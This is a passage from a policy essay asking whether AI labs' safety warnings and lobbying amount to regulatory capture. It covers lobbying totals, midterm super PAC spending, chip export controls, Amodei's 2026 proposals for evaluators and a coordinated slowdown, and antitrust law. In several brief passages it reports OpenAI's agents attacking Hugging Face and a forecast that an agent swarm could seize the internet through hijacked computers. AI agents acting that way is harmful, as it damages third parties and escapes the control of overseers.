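Altman stopped asking for a licensing requirement even though it would have been worth far more to OpenAI in 2025 than in 2023, which fits poorly with the exploitation version of the charge. By then OpenAI faced stronger competition. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best. Meta was giving away its Llama models, and xAI had built a frontier model within two years of its founding.

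The change has less sinister explanations, though not all of them are flattering. Asking for a licence in 2023 carried little risk for him, because Congress was unlikely to create an agency. By 2025 the White House and the Senate were hostile to regulation, and he had good reason to agree with them because he needed their help with power plants and data centres. He may also have changed his mind about what works. But if he tells senators roughly what they want to hear each time, his testimony is poor evidence of a plan to capture regulation.

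OpenAI changed direction again in September 2026, when, as Reuters reported, it called for mandatory national safety rules. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the Federal Trade Commission sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The attack may have persuaded the company that it needed supervision. A company under investigation also looks better if it asks for rules, and a national law might replace several state laws that OpenAI dislikes. The call for rules doesn't show which of these reasons mattered, and OpenAI's response to a bill with expensive duties would be better evidence.

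### Anthropic's campaign to keep chips out of China

Anthropic has been much more consistent in wanting the United States to restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and the exploitation version of the charge fits this policy better than it fits any of the state laws. The restrictions began before the company's campaign. Ball dates them to October 2022, under the Biden administration, and complains that the agency enforcing them has too little money and obsolete computer systems.

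Amodei argued for stronger export controls on AI chips in an essay in January 2025, just after DeepSeek's release. In January 2026 he compared selling the chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Infobae reports that Anthropic listed the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on export controls, among its lobbying subjects in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also funds Public First Action, whose priorities include export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

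Anthropic gains if the controls work. Chinese developers would have less computing power to train models that compete with Claude, many of which are open-weight and cheap. American buyers would also face less competition for scarce chips. This is close to what economists call raising rivals' costs, and it is a stronger case than most because the controls impose no matching duty on Anthropic's own training.

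Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, loses sales and has fought the export controls. In 2025 it mocked Anthropic for repeating stories about smugglers who hid chips in fake baby bumps. American start-ups that build on Chinese open-weight models may also lose if the next models are worse. That differs from the harm Sacks described when he blamed Anthropic for damaging the start-up ecosystem, because the controls would make chips easier to buy for American start-ups that train their own models.

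Two facts complicate the case for exploitation. First, Anthropic has given up revenue for its position on China. It stopped selling to companies under Chinese control in September 2025, and one of its executives told the Financial Times that this would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Second, the government has since used the same kind of power against Anthropic. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that the government halted the launch of the company's Fable model in June 2026 over cybersecurity concerns, and Fakti.bg says that it did so with export controls.

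Amodei's case for chip controls also depends less on the risk of extinction than on his fear of authoritarian governments with powerful AI. Many people in both parties with no financial stake in Anthropic share that fear. On balance, Anthropic's support for the controls shows that it lobbies for policies that would hurt its competitors, but it is weaker evidence that the company uses warnings of extinction to get those policies passed.

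### Lobbying in Washington

The labs' lobbying budgets have grown quickly from almost nothing. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz both registered to lobby for the first time in 2023. In the third quarter of that year, Anthropic spent at least $50,000, Andreessen Horowitz $120,000, and Meta $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported $1.97 million for Anthropic and $1.2 million for OpenAI in the second quarter. Infobae, based on its reading of the filings, reported $2.11 million and $1.53 million in the third. Over the nine months, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI $3.75 million.

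Meta spent more than that in the third quarter alone. Its $5.9 million was the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Both companies lobby on many subjects besides AI, so these totals overstate their spending on AI lobbying. Still, the companies that talk most about extinction don't have the most lobbyists.

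*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter. The three companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting its spending under tax rules while the other two use the method in the lobbying law. Spending rose over the year by either measure, and POGO puts the increase at nearly 60%.

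The amounts spent on lobbying don't show what the companies wanted. As Exame points out, a company's filing lists the subjects it discussed but not whether it was for or against them. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, says that the companies want to stop tougher regulation and influence the rules on data centres, model testing and open weights. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the newspaper that the companies had lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support for their industry. Her view fits the rival hypothesis, but she is a critic of the companies and the filings cannot confirm it.

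Infobae reports that, according to the filings, OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protections for companies that share information with their competitors. The request would interest Andreessen, because cartels begin with competitors sharing information. Ball gave a respectable reason for such protections in 2025. If one lab discovers a trick that defeats its model's safeguards, it ought to warn the others, but lawyers worry that such exchanges break antitrust law. Legislators could limit the protection to information about security flaws and test results, and exclude prices, customers and release dates. If OpenAI resisted that limit, there would be much stronger grounds to suspect it of seeking a cartel.

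### Two political networks and one election

Election spending shows more clearly what each side wants, because a donor has to pick a candidate. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and favors light federal rules. Public First started some months later to oppose it.

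| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway | Anthropic (to the network's nonprofit, not for elections), Dario Amodei |
| Aim | One light federal law in place of state laws | Stricter rules, and no preemption without a strong federal standard |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
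| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The figures for spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First spent more than its opponent, which contradicts Brendan Steinhauser's remark to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Steinhauser heads a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety. POGO adds that companies differ and that some favour more oversight.

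The donors to Leading the Future count against the charge of capture. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million in 2025, and Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Andreessen had warned of a cartel of AI companies two years earlier, but he and Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were now funding the same campaign against regulation.

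Their most important target was Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. When Leading the Future announced its campaign against him in November 2025, it called his bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" state law (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An affiliated group announced $10 million of advertising for a single federal law that would override state laws. If RAISE would have kept OpenAI's competitors out, it is odd that OpenAI's president backed the group campaigning against the bill's sponsor.

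Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and some of the company's staff disagreed with him. Bores lost his congressional primary in June. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman then backed out of a second gift of $25 million after employees protested about the race. Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the group in October.

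#### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) justified the February gift partly by the danger that powerful AI systems could act against their users' intentions and escape their control. Because the company tied a warning about loss of control to a political donation, critics could cite the gift in support of the first two steps of their argument, that the warnings serve an interest and that they produce regulation. Whether the donation was self-serving depends on the rules it was meant to promote.

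Anthropic would profit from some of those rules more clearly than from others. Public First Action wants the public to know more about AI companies and wants the gravest risks regulated. Anthropic would have to obey such rules and would not obviously profit from them, but it would profit from chip controls. The group also opposes preempting state laws without a strong federal standard. This position would preserve state laws that exempt small developers, and Anthropic can comply with those laws cheaply because it already does most of what they require.

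The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the February gift as money for candidates. Anthropic says that its donations pay only for education and policy work, and that Public First Action cannot use them to influence anyone's election. The restriction is real but limited in effect, because a nonprofit that pays for its research and advertising with Anthropic's money can ask other donors to pay for its campaigns. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. No more than a quarter of that had come from Anthropic.

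*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. In April, Anthropic set up an ordinary political action committee that gives to candidates of both parties and takes voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

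#### What the money bought

Leading the Future's success rate of 85% looks better than Public First's 59%, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Of the $50.7 million the two networks spent in the primaries, $21.3 million went on Bores alone. (The networks' own figures for his race add up to $23 million.)

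Its largest bet in the general election was the more than $4.1 million it spent on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That is hard to reconcile with 41 victories out of 48 unless Stan is referring mainly to close races.

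Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. The Republicans it supported did worse. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says several of them lost.

Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee their support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. But NDTV Profit points out that it is much easier to block a federal law than to pass one. Unlike Public First, Leading the Future can succeed if no federal law passes.

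According to Lau and colleagues, Meta started two super PACs in 2025 to support candidates who favour AI, and one of them pledged tens of millions of dollars for state races. That makes Meta, a large established company that critics of the labs often cast as the victim of regulatory capture, one of the main funders of opposition to state rules.

### What researchers have found about industry influence

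Wei and colleagues did the most direct study of capture in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including four in Europe. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked what outcomes would count as capture and how companies were trying to bring them about.

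Most of the interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Wei and colleagues contrast this with the public debate, which focuses on big companies that want too much regulation. Their definition of capture covers both weak and excessive regulation. It requires that industry influence cause an outcome against the public interest, so neither lobbying alone nor a bad law that industry had no part in counts as capture.

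The interviewees named these channels of influence most often:

- agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss at all, in 15 of the 17 interviews
- advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13
- academic capture, or influence over university research, in 10
- information management, or control over what policymakers learn, in 9
- status, which makes officials defer to impressive people, in 7
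- media capture, or influence over the press, in 7

Warnings of extinction could work as agenda-setting, because a legislator occupied with rogue superintelligence may have no time for copyright. Talk of a race with China, which opponents of regulation prefer, could equally have this effect. The study counts how often experts mentioned a channel but does not measure how well it works. It also predates the vote on SB 1047 and both super PAC networks. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while legislators are still debating the rules.

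Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how safety methods can serve as an argument against regulation. Companies develop encryption, synthetic data, model evaluations, alignment techniques and similar methods, and present them as answers to public concerns about privacy, fairness and safety. If a company can persuade a regulator that its evaluations already deal with the danger, the regulator has less reason to impose a duty. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, summarise the effect as a shift in oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

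This is the reverse of Andreessen's argument, since he thinks companies exaggerate the danger to get more regulation. Yew and Judge suggest that companies advertise their own solutions to avoid regulation. OpenAI's March 2025 offer to collaborate in return for relief is a fairly good example. SB 53 is more ambiguous, because it made the labs' voluntary safety frameworks a legal duty but let the companies decide most of what goes into them.

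Tran and colleagues tested another suspicion, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests about AI and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. This is only partly reassuring, because a company that can spend two million dollars a quarter on lobbyists has other ways to influence regulators.

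Ball goes further and doubts that technology companies seek barriers at all. He writes in his 2025 paper that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". In a footnote he cites one study of Amazon, which grew by working around existing antitrust law. That is thin evidence for such a broad claim, and there are partial exceptions. In 2021 Facebook told Congress that platforms should keep their legal immunity only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful content, and critics thought smaller sites would struggle to build them.

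Ball also warned about capture by groups other than the AI labs. A powerful AI regulator would attract lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies who want protection from AI, and these groups have far more practice in lobbying than Anthropic does. They might win a rule that a licensed lawyer must review any legal document an AI drafts, which would protect established law firms very effectively.

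Under his own proposal, private bodies would certify developers who chose to take part, and the certificate would protect those developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. California's SB 813, which legislators considered in 2025, used a similar design. A cynic might expect the labs to like this protection, since it is worth most to a company with hundreds of millions of users. A lab could lobby for such a bill on safety grounds and save itself a lot of money.

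### The accusers' own investments

Andreessen and Sacks have at least as much money at stake in AI policy as many of the people they accuse. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many AI companies, including Mistral, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, and reportedly bought shares in OpenAI in 2023. Andreessen joined Meta's board in 2008. His proposal that open source should face no regulatory barriers would directly benefit Mistral and Meta. Transformer's commentary *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* says the policies Andreessen spends millions to promote suit his firm's enormous AI portfolio.

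Andreessen is open about this. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, he and Horowitz present the firm's politics as a defence of start-ups, which are what the firm invests in. They argue, in effect, that what is good for new companies is good for the country. That may be true of many rules, but it doesn't address the possibility that some start-up will build something dangerous. Andreessen also has a financial interest on the other side, because a cartel of approved AI companies would make his stake in OpenAI more valuable.

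Sacks's interests attracted more attention because he held a government post. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers. His spokeswoman said he had complied with the rules and that government service had cost him money. Sacks called the story a "nothing burger" and said its anecdotes did not support its headline. The count includes many companies that merely use AI, so it overstates how much he stood to gain from any one decision. But with hundreds of such investments, Sacks was not a neutral judge of whether Anthropic's rules would hurt start-ups.

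Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors who complain of regulatory capture when the complaint serves their own interests. Their examples include Andreessen and LeCun.

Neither these interests nor Anthropic's share price proves Andreessen or Amodei wrong, but an interest is a reason to give someone's word less weight. Suppose that a chief executive has a 90% chance of warning of disaster if the danger is real. If he is just as likely to warn when it isn't, his warning is no evidence of danger. If he has only a 45% chance of warning when it isn't, his warning should double a listener's odds that the danger is real. The same calculation applies to an investor who says that a bill will destroy start-ups.

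But people can check an argument without trusting the person who made it. Fixed costs weigh more on small firms as a matter of arithmetic, and that would be true even if Andreessen had never invested. Anyone can read a bill to see whether it imposes such costs. People can also examine whether OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without first deciding what Altman hopes to gain from a national law.

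People who ignore this distinction can find capture almost anywhere. In 2026 Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, wrote in the New York Times that Congress should require independent audits of AI developers' safety claims. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile newsletter article, called the sentence about audits "the whole game" and accused Anthropic of selling capture as bipartisan wisdom. Yet Ball had served in the Trump White House as the main drafter of its AI plan, and he described himself to 80,000 Hours as a sceptic of regulation. An audit law might still favour Anthropic, depending on which companies it covered, what an audit cost and who could perform one.

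A speaker's interests matter more for claims that nobody else can check, such as Andreessen's account of his meetings with Biden's officials and Amodei's estimate of what holding back Mythos cost Anthropic.

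## The 2026 proposals: government approval, outside evaluators and an agreed slowdown

Before 2026, the evidence that Anthropic sought regulatory capture was rather weak, because the state laws it supported mostly made it publish documents it was already writing. Amodei then proposed much stronger measures, first in June that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, and then in September that competing labs should agree, with the government's help, to improve their models more slowly. The airlines Stigler described benefited from a regulator that could keep newcomers out, and an agreement among competitors to limit output is the usual definition of a cartel. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that the company would face new accusations of trying to lock in its dominance.

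### Three essays by Amodei and one from OpenAI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he had settled for transparency until then. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law could easily have required the wrong things. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary policies, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort. Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld in April, convinced him that the dangers were now clear enough for binding rules.

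His model was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Developers would have to submit any model above a threshold of training compute to a qualified outsider, who would test it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk of any of these. The testers might work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic published a draft framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would also make developers publish a risk report at least every six months.

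By September, Amodei was also alarmed that AI was speeding up the research that produces better AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could learn so much from the current models. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since researchers could have learned little from the weaker models of that time.

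Amodei also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast. The objection is reasonable, because although the attack is well documented, the forecast is only his judgement.

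The essay of 30 November turned the plan into five principles for a federal law. Three of them, on risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, developed his earlier ideas. The government could now also stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) notes in an otherwise scornful summary. The fourth would limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their successors. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help with that work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own rule sets a wait of only 14 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The fifth would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

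Some on the left thought this was far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a ban or a full pause. Either would hurt Anthropic much more than a 90-day wait would, so critics on the left can fairly say he has chosen a strict rule his company could tolerate.

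In an essay OpenAI published the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman added on X that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman want shared standards, with safeguards in place before a model crosses a threshold, but they name no body to enforce the standards. It is hard to say whom such a limit would favour, because slower companies could catch up with OpenAI but none could move far ahead of it.

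### What the rules would do to competitors

The Civil Aeronautics Board, the precedent critics cite most, is not a close match for Amodei's proposal. The Board decided whether the market had room for another airline. Amodei's testers would look only for four dangers, much as the FAA checks only whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

The FAA is an imperfect model, though. Certifying a new airliner takes years, and Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large ones, although the cost of designing an airliner would keep most newcomers out anyway. The FAA also let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A similar AI regulator might fail as critics on the left expect, by trusting the incumbents too much.

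#### The limit to frontier companies

In a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies like itself and give smaller competitors an advantage. Companies behind the frontier would face less rigorous tests, and a slowdown would restrain only the best models while others caught up.

The waiting period's effect on competition depends on its wording. Amodei thinks the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day lead is realistic. A 90-day wait that applied only to models that advance the frontier could erase much of that lead, even though the leader could continue its research with older models. If the wait applied to every large developer, the followers would lose time as well and the leader would stay in front. Anthropic's voluntary rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and a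 law with the same wording would help challengers.

In June Amodei proposed using training compute to decide which companies the law would cover. Without a revenue test like the one in SB 53, the law would also cover well-funded start-ups with no product to sell. Anthropic also proposes to review the thresholds every year and eventually replace them with measures of capability, because dangerous models will need less computing over time. This is sensible for safety, but it would gradually extend the law to smaller companies, as Ball feared.

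#### The power to block a model

A power to block models is more worrying for competition than any audit. A lab with several models on sale can survive a refusal, but a start-up that has spent all its money on one model may not. In the entry-cost model, even a small risk of such a failure can matter more to a company than paperwork. Amodei wrote in June that the release of an unsafe model "should be blocked or reversed", but developers of open-weight models cannot reverse a release. He told Baker that good rules would leave room for open-weight models and that he supported testing them as they approached the frontier. A careful agency would still have to be more certain before it approved an open release.

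The power over internal use would mostly affect the frontier labs and would take nothing from a start-up that has no frontier model. The labs use their best models to do research, so an agency that could forbid this could take away one of their main advantages.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects to the regulator itself. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does propose some protection by limiting the power to specified risks and requiring officials to follow a defined procedure. But officials could still show favouritism, which could hurt Anthropic as easily as help it. The government halted the launch of the company's Fable model in June, and Sacks, who advises the president, has accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. It would be odd for a company seeking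 protection from competitors to ask for such officials to have more power over its products.

#### A federal floor

Amodei wants any federal law to be a floor, so that states could set stricter rules in most areas, though in October 2025 he said Anthropic would prefer a single national standard. A large company can follow fifty different sets of rules more easily than a small one, so a floor could favour incumbents if states began to regulate small developers. So far, the three state laws on frontier models mostly spare small developers. But a company that hoped to control a federal regulator would want that regulator to have the last word, and a floor would let any state legislature overrule a lenient decision.

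### Sacks tells the labs to go ahead

Sacks, by then chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered the September essay the next day, 13 September, in a long post on X that Townhall (2026) reprinted. He wrote that Amodei and Altman had a "duopoly" on frontier intelligence, whether measured by market share, revenue growth or model capability. If their unreleased models frightened them, he told them to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also accused them of pretending to need a suspension of antitrust law, an approval process that would supersede product liability, and evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier. He wrote that demanding their preferred rules first would look like blackmail. If they did not slow down, he would regard the whole affair as another attempt at regulatory capture, or an "election-season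 psyop".

This was a better argument than Sacks's attack on Clark's speech, because it included a test that the labs could pass, and they have passed part of it. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman had said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. Anthropic delayed its next model and put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better. Sacks promised goodwill if the labs slowed down, but he also said in advance that slowing down would just be good business, since customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack would bring enormous lawsuits. So on his account, the labs could show that they weren't seeking capture by slowing down, but this wouldn't show that they were acting from conscience.

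His claim of a duopoly soon looked out of date. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the latest, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents compiled by the research firm Artificial Analysis. Google's claim covers only coding, and none of this shows that its AI revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's. But two companies hardly have a duopoly on capability if a third can plausibly claim first place in an important field two months later.

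The claim also undermines part of Sacks's case. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies at the frontier, a rule limited to frontier companies would burden only those two, so it would not keep out any current rival. But a duopoly would make a cartel easier, because two companies can agree and watch each other more easily than ten can. His suspicion of an agreement between the labs is therefore much better founded than his complaint about evaluators.

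### Why a frightened lab might not slow down alone

Sacks assumes that a lab leader who really fears his next model will hold it back whatever his rivals do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests he might not, because the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated.

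The following numbers are illustrative. Labs A and B each choose to slow down or to race. If they make the same choice, each earns a profit of 10. If only one races, it earns 16 and the other earns 4. Each lab then subtracts the harm it expects from a disaster, which is 6 if both race, 5 if one races and 1 if neither does. The harm falls only a little when only one lab slows down, because the other still builds the dangerous model.

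| Illustrative payoffs | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets −1, B gets 11 |
| A races | A gets 11, B gets −1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B slows down, A gets 11 by racing and 9 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and −1 by slowing down. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. They get 4 each, when they could have had 9 each if both had slowed down. Both labs believe in the danger, so a leader's refusal to slow down unless his rival does too doesn't prove that he is insincere. He also has an honest reason to want a law that binds his rival.

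But this works only if the fear is fairly mild. Suppose the expected harms are ten times as large, at 60, 50 and 10, and profits stay the same. If B races, A now gets −50 by racing and −46 by slowing down. If B slows down, A gets −34 by racing and 0 by slowing down, so A should slow down whatever B does. Sacks's challenge therefore gets stronger as the disaster Amodei describes gets worse.

Amodei can still answer that one lab's restraint would barely reduce the danger, because others would soon build the same thing. Google's progress supports this argument, as does that of Chinese developers, who he says are usually 6 to 12 months behind. The argument is weaker for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. OpenAI could have prevented that attack by holding its agents back, even if Google had not slowed down.

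### How a cartel would look

The same table describes a price cartel if "slow down" means charging high fares and "race" means undercutting. Two airlines would get 9 each if both charged high fares and 4 each if both cut them, but either could get 11 by undercutting the other. Both would welcome a regulator that banned discounts. A lab leader who says he can slow down only if his competitors do is describing the same incentives as an airline boss who says he can stop discounting only if his competitors do.

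The airlines' improvement from 4 to 9 comes at their passengers' expense. The labs' profits are 10 each whether both race or both slow down, so their improvement comes entirely from a smaller chance of disaster, which benefits everyone else too. A real agreement could both reduce the danger and raise profits. Training is so expensive that two labs might save billions by agreeing to do less of it, even if they sincerely feared the result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

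Higher profits would therefore not be enough to expose a cartel. Other evidence would be more useful:

| Evidence | Expected of a safety agreement | Expected of a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies agree on | Training and internal use of the most dangerous models | Prices, customers or the release of ordinary products |
| How they treat companies that are catching up | Leave them alone until they reach the frontier | Seek rules that hold them back |
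| What they do with the time | Safety research that outsiders can inspect | Cut spending and keep the savings |
| When the limits end | When models pass agreed tests | When a rival gives up, or never |

Amodei's written proposals mostly fit the middle column. What the companies say to one another in private may not, which is one reason such talks are legally suspect in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal in itself and are unlikely to accept safety as an excuse. If the restraint is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. Labs that promised one another to develop models more slowly would face much more legal risk than labs that did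 safety research together and set their own timetables.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The engineers may well have believed this, and some cheap bridges probably are dangerous, but the Court would not let competitors decide for themselves that the public was better off without competition.

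Sacks is right that a lab can slow down on its own, since the law concerns agreements. Congress could also impose the same limit on every lab.

Amodei has asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as a narrow waiver that would let companies cooperate on safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes a decent case for protecting safety cooperation, which resembles Ball's but covers joint testing as well as shared information. A broad exemption would benefit incumbents more than anything else in the 2026 proposals, because today's leaders would set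 the pace and a newcomer would have to accept it or compete against all of them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

Antitrust experts are also wary. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically mixed panel whether AI companies needed an exemption from antitrust law. Almost nobody wanted Congress to write one. Most thought existing law could handle genuine cooperation, though many wanted antitrust agencies to give guidance, such as telling companies in advance whether they would challenge a plan. One panellist recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

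Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 September, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They have no leaked emails or minutes, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They make the effect version of the charge, arguing that the agreement harms consumers even if everyone who made it was sincere.

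Such an agreement may be hard to maintain. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, notes that Zuckerberg does not want to take part in one and that technology executives are used to cutthroat competition. In the illustrative table, two labs that slowed down while Meta raced would give up profit and still face most of the danger. This makes a voluntary cartel less likely but gives the labs a stronger reason to seek a law that would bind Meta.

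### Audits and lawsuits

In his September column for Townhall, Erickson complained that Amodei had asked for audits without mentioning product liability. To illustrate his point about costs, suppose an audit costs every company $10 million a year, while lawsuits cost a company 1% of its revenue on average. Lawsuits would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue $500 million, and one with $20 million in revenue $200,000. The large company would much prefer audits, and the small one would prefer lawsuits. If Anthropic were offering to accept audits in place of liability, Erickson would have good grounds for suspicion.

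In November Amodei offered to accept both. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that regulation should not replace or weaken existing liability, and that a company should remain liable for harm even if it complied with AI law. This contradicts Sacks's description of an approval process that would supersede product liability. Amodei also passed up the protection from lawsuits in Ball's plan, though a lab seeking favours would have had good reason to request it.

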